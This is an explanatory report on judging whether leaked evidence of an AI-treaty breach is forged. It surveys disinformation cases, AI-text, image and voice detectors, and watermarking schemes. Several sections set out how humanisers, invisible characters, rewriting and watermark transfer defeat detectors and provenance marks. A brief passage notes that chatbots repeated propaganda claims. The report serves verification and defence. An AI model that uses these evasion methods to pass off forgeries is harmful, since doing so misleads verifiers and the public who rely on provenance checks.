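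Other operations spread further before anyone stopped them. In February 2026, a fake news site used the name and photograph of a reporter at *Le Parisien* to accuse President Emmanuel Macron of links to Jeffrey Epstein. NewsGuard, which tracks disinformation, contacted the reporter at 1.22 a.m. The site was offline later that day, but by then the story had over a million views. In Germany, one TikTok video with false claims reached 1.7 million views, according to Alliance4Europe's *Storm-1516 and R-FBI*.

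View counts can mislead, however. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* attributes 55 million views to a set of false claims about France. Of the 38,877 posts that spread them, only 1,284, or about 3%, came from accounts based in France. An earlier NewsGuard audit found that leading Western chatbots repeated the operation's claims 32% of the time. Newer models may do better, but if a verifier asks a chatbot whether other sources support a leak, the chatbot could cite the forger's own websites as confirmation.

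### A contractor's internal files

Outsiders can only reconstruct such campaigns from their traces. Several dozen files leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations firm under American, British and EU sanctions, show them from the inside. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes the files, which include internal reports and screenshots of chats with officials of the Russian presidential administration. The operations described in the files are faked news stories and staged vandalism. Forged paperwork barely appears in the published accounts.

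RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes one of the agency's internal reports, which covers a video posing as a story from the Saudi-based network Al Arabiya. The video claimed that Zelensky had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai. It went online on 4 June 2025, and metadata dates the report to 9 June. The report estimates that the story could have reached 86 million views, but credits the agency's 19 contractors with only a little over 10 million. Nobody has verified either number, and the agency had reason to impress its client. The report also notes that a Ukrainian government centre had debunked the story, so the agency could evidently count a hoax as a success even after it was exposed. A state that plants a treaty allegation might likewise be satisfied with a few weeks of suspicion.

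The most troubling case for a verifier is a plan, apparently never carried out, to deface a Paris monument to Charles de Gaulle in the name of Ukrainian nationalists. It involved no digital forgery. The planners expected the police to catch the vandals, so they required people who sincerely believed they were working for Ukraine on the orders of a charity founded by Zelensky's wife. Under questioning, the vandals would have supported a false accusation while telling the truth as they knew it. An intelligence service could similarly deceive an AI developer's employee, for example by letting them find a forged file. Interviewers would then meet an honest witness with genuine credentials.

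The leak is itself insider evidence, and reporters had to decide whether to believe it. Some of it matches outside records. One file describes in detail, with previously unpublished photographs, an operation to leave pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris, for which Serbian courts had convicted three men. A chat from before 23 January 2025 mentions a forthcoming statement by a retired French general that peace would come on Moscow's terms, and the Russian news agency TASS published an interview to that effect in April. A forger working in 2026 could have written the chat to fit the interview, which weakens this match as evidence. The verdicts are better evidence that the operation took place, because the leaker did not control the courts, but they do not authenticate every file in the collection.

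### Which of the forgeries needed AI

Fakes of ordinary office documents now routinely appear on social media. A purported Homeland Security memo about iPhones appeared on X on 17 November 2026. Lead Stories declared it fake the next day, after three detectors classified the image as AI-made and a fourth tool found a watermark indicating that it had been made or edited with OpenAI's software. The watermark alone does not prove the memo was fake, because someone could have used an image model to sharpen a photograph of a genuine memo. Only the agency could say whether it had sent the message, and it had not yet replied to questions.

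| Case | Forgery | Time until exposure | What exposed it | Was AI necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky, 2022 | Video announcing surrender | Hours | Visible flaws and a genuine video in reply | Yes, in practice |
| Slovak election, 2023 | Recording about buying votes | Denied at once | Denials and fact-checkers | Perhaps not |
| Arup, 2024 | Video call with colleagues | About a week | A question to head office | Yes, in practice |
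| Pikesville, 2024 | Recording of a principal | Over three months | Account records and audio analysis | Perhaps not |
| Dubai apartment, 2025 | Television report | Apparently days | Fact-checkers | Unknown |
| Macron and Epstein, 2026 | Newspaper article | Under a day | NewsGuard and the named reporter | No |
| Glucksmann, 2026 | Article, documents, voices and video | Days | The named journalist and French authorities | Only for the voices |
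| Government memo, 2026 | Image of a memo | One day | Detectors and a watermark | No |

The answers in the last column are judgements about what a forger could have done without AI. A skilled impressionist might have managed the Slovak or the Pikesville recording, but the athletic director in the Pikesville case is unlikely to have known one. A fake memo takes ten minutes to type in a word processor. AI made the greatest difference where the forger needed a particular person's face or voice, and much less where the evidence was text. This should not reassure a treaty verifier much, since many leaks would be text, which people could always fake.

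Forgers also combine AI with older methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed research institute in Israel whose promoters, working from Russia, used ChatGPT to write social media posts advertising it. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The copied articles made the institute look authoritative. OpenAI first noticed the campaign because of the ChatGPT posts, but a forger who runs an open-weight model leaves no such trail with a provider.

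In these cases, impersonation for money worked until someone checked through another channel, while most of the political fakes were publicly denied or rebutted within days. The person being impersonated was often the first to object. But a leak attributed to an anonymous employee has no named author who could disown it, and the accused developer's denial counts for little.

### The forgeries nobody has found

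Every case in the table is known because somebody exposed it. A forgery that everyone still believes is counted as genuine evidence, so if good fakes are harder to expose, any list of known fakes overrepresents crude ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that forgers make 80 crude fakes and 20 good ones, and that investigators expose 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the good ones. The public record then contains 72 crude fakes and 2 good ones. Good fakes make up a fifth of the total but under 3% of the record, so a reader of the record would conclude that forgers are mostly incompetent. Of the 26 unexposed fakes, 18 are good.

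The strength of the bias depends on the crime. Stolen money shows up as a loss in the accounts, so even a perfect impersonation tends to be discovered, although the company may not disclose it. Hong Kong police described the Arup fraud in February 2024 without naming the firm, which confirmed only in May that it was the victim. A planted treaty allegation causes no such loss, and an inspection that finds nothing doesn't prove the allegation false, because the violator may have moved the equipment in time. The rapid exposure of political fakes is therefore weak evidence that a verifier would catch planted reports as quickly.

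Press coverage probably understates the share of forgeries that succeed, but it probably exaggerates AI's share of forgery, because a deepfake makes a better news story than a doctored invoice. The Social Design Agency files are valuable partly because they are less affected by this selection. They include plans that nobody carried out and operations that the press never reported, though a leaker still chose which files to pass on.

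None of the cases above is an AI-forged allegation that a state broke a treaty. No treaty on frontier AI development is in force, so nobody can yet have forged evidence of a breach of one. For nuclear and chemical treaties, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because governments often pass allegations to inspectors in confidence and a failed forgery might never become public.

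In an older case that did not involve AI, the International Atomic Energy Agency received letters in February 2003 that purported to document an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. Its experts compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and on 7 March the agency told the UN Security Council that the letters were not authentic. The check took about a month and succeeded because the inspectors could obtain real letters from a government other than the one accused. The United States and its allies, who also had other arguments for war, invaded Iraq less than two weeks after the agency's report.

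## Detecting machine-made text, images and audio

Inspectors could check the Niger letters against genuine ones, but a verifier holding a memo from inside an AI developer usually has nothing to compare it with. Detectors are attractive in such cases because they give a result in seconds and need no cooperation from the accused party. A detector is software that assesses, from a file's content alone, whether a machine made it. Fact-checkers ran several on the fake Homeland Security memo, and detectors correctly classified the Pikesville recording.

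A detector gives each file a score, and its operator chooses the score above which a file counts as machine-made. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files, so a detector's accuracy has to be described with two numbers. The miss rate is the share of machine-made files that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine files that are flagged. Pangram, a company that sells a text detector, says it has built versions that catch nearly all disguised machine text but does not release them because they flag more human writing. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, researchers there recommend that an organisation first set the false positive rate it can tolerate, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors at that rate. A treaty verifier should also want a low false positive rate, since each false positive could lead it to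 discard a true report.

### How text detectors work

Some text detectors measure how predictable the words are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and machine text tends to consist of words that the model considers likely. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a language model assigns four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. If a writer makes two odd choices and the probabilities are 1/2, 1/50, 1/4 and 1/100, the perplexity is about 14. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. The commercial detector GPTZero uses perplexity and its variation across a text, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

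Other detectors, including Pangram's, are trained classifiers. Their developers train a neural network on many human and machine texts, and it learns which features separate the two. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, point out that a classifier may learn quirks of its training examples that do not carry over to other texts, and that a predictability score depends on how well the model that computes it fits the text.

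Predictability seems to be a poor way to detect text from the newest models. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had two 2026 models rewrite passages from American federal agencies in a stereotypically machine-like style. Two well-known predictability detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, gave the machine version a higher score than a human passage in fewer than 40% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

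Commercial detectors do much better on plain machine text than on text that imitates a particular author. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages that people had written before 2022 and on passages by three leading models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. When the models worked from a simple prompt, each detector missed at most 1% of their passages. When the models were shown five passages by an author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18%, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing. The scientific figures are more relevant to a technical memo, and a forger who has stolen genuine memos also has examples of the style to imitate.

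### Why two tests of disguised text disagree

A market has grown for "humanisers", tools that rewrite machine-made text so that detectors classify it as human-written. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how well these tools work.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 abstracts of academic articles. They had a Google model polish each abstract or write a new one from the article, then ran the results through a commercial humaniser. Before humanising, the detectors Pangram and GPTZero missed 14% to 19% and 38% to 44% of the machine versions, respectively. Afterwards, both missed at least 96%.

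Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, report far better results. They tested a newer version of Pangram on a range of published datasets containing machine text disguised with humanisers or by other means. Its detection rate fell by only 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 6.4 points for their own detector, IdeaLens.

Part of the difference comes from the software version. Karr and colleagues used Pangram 3.2. Rajendhran and colleagues used its successor, Pangram 4, which was released in May and was better at catching humanised text, according to Pangram (2026). But when they ran Pangram 4 on the older abstracts from Karr's study, it still classified 91% of the humanised ones as human. The comparison is rough because the two teams did not use exactly the same selection of abstracts, but the upgrade appears to have made little difference on these texts.

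The average of 4.9 points covers only texts whose ideas and wording both came from a machine. It excludes those abstracts because Rajendhran and colleagues wanted to know who had supplied the ideas, and they counted the abstracts as human ideas in machine wording.

Humanised text is also harder to detect when it is short. The abstracts were about 180 words long before humanising. In a collection of humanised essays, Pangram 4 caught 99.9% of those with at least 500 words and 85% of the shorter ones. An internal memo may be long enough for a reliable result, but emails are often too short.

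Finally, humanisers vary in effectiveness and change over time. Wang and colleagues examined October 2026 outputs from 11 commercial tools, based on source texts that included blog posts, news articles and business emails. Seven commercial detectors had rated how likely each output was to be human-written. The average rating ranged from 0.13 for the least effective tool to 0.96 for the most effective. The least effective tool was the one that had defeated both detectors in Karr's study. The two studies used different texts and detectors, and perhaps different tool settings, so the reason for the different results is unknown.

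The two studies are therefore compatible. The newest detectors catch most disguised text, but some combinations of tool and text still get past them almost every time. A verifier should give more weight to those combinations than to the average, because a forger can choose the tool.

Humanising is risky for the forger because it can alter details in the text. Wang and colleagues compared outputs with their sources and found that every tool changed or dropped a number, name or quoted passage in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained one. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. They checked only 20 such documents per tool, using a program, so the rates are approximate. An altered figure in one memo may contradict another file in the same leak, and a verifier can find that contradiction without a detector.

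### Human text that looks machine-made

Small edits can also make detectors mistake human writing for a machine's. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) applied the same edits to human and machine documents and scored both with nine freely available detectors, each set to flag 1% of unedited human documents. After they inserted invisible characters, one detector flagged 98% of the human documents in one collection, and two detectors flagged all 1,440 in another. Earlier studies had edited only the machine texts, so some detectors seemed to improve when they were actually flagging nearly everything.

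Removing the invisible characters brought the false positive rate back to about 1%. A verifier can do this before running a detector, but should work on a copy because the clean-up changes the file's hash. Shill and Nandi did not test Pangram or GPTZero, which may already clean their input.

Short texts are a harder problem because cleaning them up doesn't make them longer. At the threshold meant to flag 1% of human documents, the detector RADAR flagged 61% of human passages cut to 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate stayed at 1%, but its detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. Many chat messages are shorter than 50 words. Joining all the messages in a conversation would give the detector more text, but would mix several people's writing.

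### Photographs of things and papers

Image generators leave statistical traces in the pixels, such as unusual textures or repeating patterns too faint for people to notice. Some detectors learn these traces from examples made by known generators, and they tend to lose accuracy when a generator with a new design appears. Others learn only from real photographs and flag images that don't match what they learned.

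Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested photographs of the kind people submit in everyday legal disputes. Their collection, SLED-1400, contains 200 real pictures in ten categories, including damaged cars, spoiled food, delivered parcels and receipts. A language model described each picture, and six image generators each produced a picture from the description, giving 1,200 synthetic counterparts. The researchers showed each of 136 people without forensic training ten real and ten synthetic pictures.

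The participants were right 64.8% of the time. They judged 35% of the synthetic pictures real and 36% of the real ones synthetic. They caught 93% of the pictures from the weakest generator but only 48.5% and 51.0% of those from the two strongest, which is no better than guessing. The quickest fifth of answers were right 72% of the time and the slowest fifth 61%, presumably because people hesitated over the hard pictures.

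Four multimodal AI models, which can analyse images as well as text, correctly classified all 200 real photographs but detected only 44% of the synthetic images on average. They detected an average of 5.9% of the images made by Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Gemini 3 Pro, also made by Google, detected 7% of those images.

The verifier should therefore take it seriously when a model classifies a photograph as synthetic, but with some caution, because a model that wrongly flags 1.5% of real photographs would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them. The verifier learns very little from a classification of "real", at least when the forger may have used a strong generator.

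Asking several models helps less than it would if they made their mistakes independently. In that case, about 10% of the synthetic pictures would have got past all four models, but 39% did. People's mistakes overlapped less with the models', so adding a human reviewer helps more than adding another model. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes, which all four models had confidently accepted, because nobody would plate them together.

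Three specialised detectors did even worse, catching 0%, 1% and 9% of the synthetic pictures. These results are weak evidence about the best current products, because two of the three detectors date from 2020 and 2023, before any of the six generators existed.

Receipts are the category closest to insider evidence, and people were most suspicious of them. They called 51.3% of the real receipts fake, citing creases, blurred patches and crooked edges, which are normal in photographs of thin, folded paper. They also caught 71% of the synthetic receipts. But if a receipt is as likely to be forged as genuine, an untrained person's verdict of "fake" raises the probability of forgery only from 50% to 58%. The best of the four models judged 90% of the receipts correctly, so it would be a better judge of an employee's leaked photograph of a crumpled invoice than a panel of laypeople.

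Trained document examiners might do better than the volunteers, who could not zoom in and knew nothing about where the pictures came from. But Tan and colleagues had told the volunteers to expect fakes, and the generators date from late 2025 and early 2026.

### Recorded voices

Most voice-cloning systems first compute how a sentence should sound, then use a component called a vocoder to turn the result into a sound wave. Vocoders leave traces in the spectrum, the distribution of a sound's energy across frequencies. Other clues include how long each vowel lasts, how the pitch moves, and where the speaker pauses or breathes. The experts in the Pikesville case relied partly on such clues.

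*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) explains when these methods fail. Compression, background noise, echoes and re-recording through a loudspeaker can all hide spectral traces. Clues from pronunciation and timing are harder to fake, but they vary with language and dialect, and software needs a clear and fairly long recording to measure them. Detectors also do worse on cloning systems that were not in their training data. An employee's secret recording is likely to be noisy, and a messaging app may also compress it, so a forger can blame a fake's poor quality on the same conditions.

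In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people listened to clips of English speech and judged whether each was real or fake. The fakes came from 138 voice systems. The game copied one from 2021, which had 472 players and 13 systems.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips judged correctly | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine clips judged correctly | 72.7% | 64.1% |
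| All clips judged correctly by the software detector | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Listeners in 2026 were almost as good at catching fakes as those in 2021, but they more often mistook genuine speech for fake. A listener's verdict of "fake" is therefore weaker evidence of forgery than it was. If a recording has a 50% chance of being forged before anyone listens, the verdict raises that chance to 66% on the 2026 figures, compared with 73% on the 2021 figures.

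Müller and Choong attribute the change to growing scepticism, which is plausible, but the genuine clips had also changed. They came from three collections, at least two of which did not exist in 2021, so some of the fall may be due to recordings that sound less natural. The players were also volunteers. The overall figure for fakes was stable, but it differed between systems. Listeners caught 61% of the fakes from commercial services, the kind the Pikesville forger used, and more than 75% of those from some older designs.

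The software detector was more accurate than the listeners on every type of voice system, but its accuracy fell to about 84% on two of the modern types. The researchers had built it themselves and trained it partly on private data. A verifier that buys a detector and uses it on a muffled recording of a meeting should not expect 94.5% accuracy.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that a leaked memo is as likely to be forged as genuine. The verifier runs a detector that never flags genuine text but misses 96% of forgeries, as in the humanised part of Karr's study. The memo passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is forged is now

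(0.5 × 0.96) / (0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.48 / 0.98,

or 49%. The test has moved the probability by one percentage point.

The same calculation gives very different results for other kinds of forgery. Each row of the table starts from a probability of 50% and assumes a false positive rate of zero, which is close to the rate the studies found.

| Type of forgery and detector | Share missed | Probability of forgery after a clean result |
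|---|---|---|
| Plain machine text, Pangram 4 (Rajendhran and colleagues) | 3% | 3% |
| Imitated style, Pangram 3.3.2 (Epoch AI) | 10% | 9% |
| Imitated style in scientific writing, Pangram 3.3.2 (Epoch AI) | 25% | 20% |
| Humanised abstracts, Pangram 4 (Rajendhran and colleagues) | 91% | 48% |
| Photographs from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, average of four AI models (Tan and colleagues) | 94% | 48% |

The verifier does not know which row applies, because that depends on how the forger worked. A clean result is good evidence against a careless forgery, such as the food-delivery hoax, but almost no evidence against one made by an intelligence service, and no evidence against one typed by hand.

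None of these studies tested chat logs or training configurations, although both would be central to a treaty case. The nearest material is the business emails in the humaniser audit, the receipts in SLED-1400 and the passages that Shill and Nandi cut to 50 words. Configuration files would probably be the hardest for detectors. They consist mostly of setting names and numbers in an order set by the software, so a genuine file is about as predictable as a forged one, and there is hardly any writing style to measure. Until somebody tests detectors on such files, a verifier has no miss rate or false positive rate to put into the calculation.

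### Genuine documents that a model helped to write

In August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that the detector Pangram classified as entirely AI-generated. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." The newspaper's opinion editor said that nobody could doubt it was his genuine opinion. The article was not a forgery, even though the detector may well have been right about the wording.

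A detector may also correctly report machine text in a genuine leaked memo. Many employees now write with the help of a language model, and staff at an AI developer presumably do so more than most. One of them may have used a model to tidy up a memo about a real training run. The leaker's covering message may also be machine-written, for instance because a frightened employee wants to hide a recognisable style. Its wording does not show whether the attached files are authentic.

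It is hard to say how common such documents are. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the lowest figure. It applied Pangram to 32,516 financial analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024 and found machine text in 105 of them, or about 0.3%. Those reports are formal publications and at least two years old. In Karr's study, Pangram flagged none of the academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 15% of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of the recent authors had probably used AI, though the researchers could not check.

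Detectors also disagree about text that a person wrote and a model then revised. Pangram 3.2 flagged 80% of the recent abstracts after a model had polished them. Perrone and Romano found that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught over 90% of text that a model had written from scratch, but only 15% and 31%, respectively, of human text that a model had rewritten. Machine translation may be less of a problem. In tests by Rajendhran and colleagues, Pangram 4 classified 99.9% of nearly 1,500 translated peer reviews as human. An honest employee's memo could therefore pass or fail depending on which detector the verifier used and whether a model had revised or translated the memo.

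A positive result is weaker evidence of forgery when employees also use models to polish genuine memos. Suppose half of a developer's genuine memos have been polished this way, and the detector flags 80% of those and none of the others. It then flags 40% of all genuine memos. If it also flags 97% of forgeries, a positive result raises the probability of forgery from 50% to 71%, which is far from proof. If the forger used an effective humaniser and the detector flags only 4% of forgeries, a positive result lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. The flagged memo is then probably genuine, because the honest employee didn't try to hide the model's help.

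IdeaLens tries to establish where a document's ideas came from. It reduces the document to an outline of its points and classifies the outline, ignoring the wording. When models wrote documents from detailed human outlines, IdeaLens flagged only 7% of them, while Pangram 4 flagged 92%. This could protect some honest employees who write with AI. But a false accusation that a person invents and a model writes up also consists of human ideas, and IdeaLens cannot determine whether those ideas are true.

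Karr and colleagues advise universities never to punish a student on a detector's score alone, and to look at drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation. A treaty verifier can likewise question a leaker who is willing to talk, but the drafts and revision history of a memo by the leaker's colleague are usually on the accused developer's computers.

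## Watermarks in model output

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a model's operator adds to the output and can check for later, which makes the output easier to detect. Gemini identified the badge in the food-delivery hoax as AI-generated by this method.

### Counting green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a text watermark simple enough to check by hand. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model picks a token, the software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, written γ, often one half. The software makes every green token somewhat more likely, and the model then chooses as usual. The software draws new lists for each token,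 so a word can be green in one place and red in another, and readers don't notice any word being favoured.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, even without the model. In a text of T tokens that nobody marked, about γT will be green by chance. If the count is G, the usual measure of surprise is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, 130 of them green, and γ = 0.5. Chance would produce about 100 green tokens, with a typical fluctuation of √50, or about 7.07. So z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, and an unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as marked when z is above 4. About 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed that threshold.

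The result depends heavily on length. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example, z is 0.3 × √T. A chat message of 50 tokens scores 2.1, and nearly 2% of unmarked messages of that length would score at least as high. A report of 800 tokens scores 8.5. A text whose tokens are all green still needs at least 16 of them to reach 4.

The watermark also depends on the model having more than one plausible next word. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", a model will write "dog" whatever colour the watermark assigns to that word. Computer code is often just as predictable, and so are the setting names in a training configuration.

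A different problem is that repetition could give a human writer's text a high z. The formula treats each token as a separate coin toss, but if a memo contains "training run" 30 times, "run" has the same colour every time. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), a test of seven text and three image schemes, therefore counts each distinct pair of neighbouring tokens only once. A verifier should do the same, since technical documents contain a lot of repetition.

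### SynthID for text and for images

Google DeepMind uses the name SynthID for several watermarks that work in different ways. The text version chooses each token through a tournament. The model samples several candidates according to its normal probabilities, and the watermark scores each one using the key and the preceding words. Candidates are compared in pairs, the higher-scoring one advances, and the last one left goes into the text.

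Suppose each word is randomly given a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and "grey" meets "overcast" in the tournament. The winner scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, so it scores 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time for words in unmarked text. A detector with the key averages the scores over the text and checks whether the average is higher than chance would produce. In predictable text, both candidates are often the same word and the tournament changes nothing, so this mark is also weak there.

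Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of this method. It compares the watermark to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as random as before, but anyone who knows the digits can recognise the game afterwards. Anthropic also cites a test in which Google watermarked part of Gemini's live output and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

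*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark for images that is added after the picture is finished. One neural network makes changes to the picture that are too small to see, and a second network reads them. The method works with pictures from any generator, so other companies can use it. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by the time of the paper. The mark is designed to survive everyday changes such as compression, which matters for leaks because they often arrive as screenshots or pass through a messaging app.

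### Which providers mark their output

For years, companies marked images much more readily than text. OpenAI already attached content credentials, a form of signed provenance data, to its images, and in May 2026 it added the SynthID watermark. Its public checker now checks images, audio files and PDFs for both signals, but OpenAI does not list plain text as a supported format. OpenAI warns that a positive result shows only that its tools generated the image, not that the image is accurate or in its proper context.

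Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI output, including text, in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The Commission published the code in June as a voluntary way to comply. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the code does not rely on one technique because none is yet effective, interoperable, robust and reliable all at once.

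Under the code, most content needs two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that texts under 200 tokens need no mark at all. That limit is roughly 150 English words, more than most chat messages contain. Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) reports that they may limit text detection to verified experts because its results are less reliable.

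At least two of the largest providers now mark ordinary text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text is marked worldwide, including when customers use them through other companies' cloud services. The mark may be unreliable under some settings for six of the older models. Anthropic offers its text detector only to selected organisations, such as regulators, law enforcement, the media and independent researchers.

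OpenAI followed on 5 October with a watermark called textGrain. API customers could switch it on immediately, and *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT text in the EU would carry it within weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

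The textGrain watermark limits how far the key can steer each choice, in proportion to how undecided the model is at that point. This preserves more of the model's own randomness, but *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that it also weakens the signal. Rijo reports a detection rate of about 80% for 200-token passages, with a target of one false alarm per 100 unmarked passages. Changing a quarter of the words lowers the rate to 17%.

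### Why a missing mark proves nothing

Suppose a memo is as likely to be forged as genuine, and that the verifier somehow knows that any forger would have used a model with textGrain. If OpenAI's detector finds no mark in 200 tokens, the probability of forgery falls from 50% to 17%. If the forger would also have changed a quarter of the words, it falls only to 46%.

The verifier does not know which model a forger used. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that would add the mark and can leave it out. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI were not on the European Commission's November list of the code's signatories, although the law still applies to them if they serve the EU market. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li et al., 2025) notes that China has its own marking rules. But neither set of rules gives a verifier control over a model that already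 runs on someone's own computer, and a state with an intelligence service and enough chips can train its own model.

Researchers have also removed image watermarks that companies had already deployed. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could.

Long texts are harder to clean than short ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a text of 1,000 green tokens and calculated that even the most damaging changes to 200 of them would leave z at about 6.3. But editing can go on for longer than that. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that no watermark can be strong in the sense that removing it must spoil the text or picture. The proof rests on two assumptions:

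- The attacker can judge whether a changed version is still as good as the original.
- The attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality and that could, over many repetitions, lead to almost any other good answer to the same request.

Under these assumptions, repeated changes can turn the text into any other good answer. Only a small share of good answers can carry the mark, because otherwise the detector would often find it in texts that nobody had marked. After enough changes, the text will therefore almost certainly be unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

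Both assumptions become more plausible as models get better at judging and rewriting text. They are less plausible for a set of forged documents, because each rewritten memo has to agree with every other file. The commercial humanisers that Wang, Zhu and Chen tested often changed numbers and names, and a forger who cannot reliably notice such errors does not meet the first assumption. The theorem also does not guarantee that removal is easy. However, a forger who can run an unmarked model has little need to remove a watermark.

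### Marks on genuine evidence

A watermark can also harm an honest leaker. If an accused party could put one on a genuine photograph of a secret data centre, it could cite the mark as proof that the photograph was fake. Cao and colleagues distinguish robustness, a mark's ability to survive changes, from security, which includes resistance to forgery. A mark that is hard to remove may still be easy to copy onto something else.

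In *Reject and Report*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) study this danger in watermarks embedded in the random noise from which an image model starts. Earlier work had shown that an attacker may need only one marked picture to transfer its mark to an unrelated image. One demonstration in *Reject and Report* uses a real photograph from an American military image library. In the paper's tests, the best existing defence, SemBind, accepted up to 55% of marks transferred to real photographs. When it rejected one, it classified the picture as unmarked, so nobody would learn of the attempt.

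Tripwire-WM stores a short coded description of a picture's content alongside the watermark. It generates a draft, computes the description, and then generates the final picture with the description hidden in the starting noise. If an attacker copies the watermark onto a photograph, the description comes with it and doesn't match what the photograph shows. The detector can then report a forgery, which would give a treaty verifier valuable evidence that somebody was trying to discredit the photograph.

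In one set of tests, the attacker had the same image model as the owner. Tripwire-WM flagged every mark transferred to a real photograph as forged. It accepted at most 1.8% of forgeries in which the attacker generated a new picture carrying an old mark. It also recognised at least 99% of genuine marked pictures.

These results depend on the attacker having no access to the detector and not knowing the trained network that computes the descriptions. They do not apply to SynthID's image mark, which works on finished pictures.

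Genuine text can carry a watermark that nobody forged. Anthropic explains that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. An employee who has Claude translate a genuine Chinese memo into English, or rewrite it completely, before sending it will therefore send a marked text. An accused party could also circulate a rewritten copy of a real leak and invite journalists to test it for the watermark. The verifier should ask the leaker for the original file in the original language rather than rely on a copy from the internet.

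### What a found mark is worth

A watermark is weaker evidence of forgery if genuine documents often carry one too. Suppose that 30% of forged memos carry a watermark because the forger used a marked model and didn't alter its output, and that 20% of genuine memos carry one because an employee wrote them with the same model. If a detector finds 80% of watermarks and has a false alarm rate of 1%, about 25% of forged memos and 17% of genuine memos will test positive.

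| Evidence | Forgeries with a mark | Genuine items with a mark | Probability of forgery if a mark is found | If none is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo, employees write without AI | 25% | 1% | 96% | 43% |
| Memo, one in five written with AI | 25% | 17% | 60% | 47% |
| Photograph | 25% | 0.5% | 98% | 43% |

All the shares are assumptions except the detector's accuracy on text, which follows OpenAI's figures. A watermark on a supposed photograph is strong evidence against it because a camera would not normally add one, although AI editing could have added it to a genuine photograph. A watermark in a memo is much weaker evidence if employees write with AI. The check mostly catches careless forgers, so finding no watermark barely changes the odds that the evidence is fabricated.

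A text mark is more useful when it conflicts with the document's date. Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. If a memo supposedly written in 2025 carries it, somebody had Claude write or rework the text much later. The leaker can then say whether Claude was used to translate the memo and produce the original. Unlike the per-copy fingerprints an employer can add to its documents, the mark holds no information about the user, so it cannot show who was responsible.

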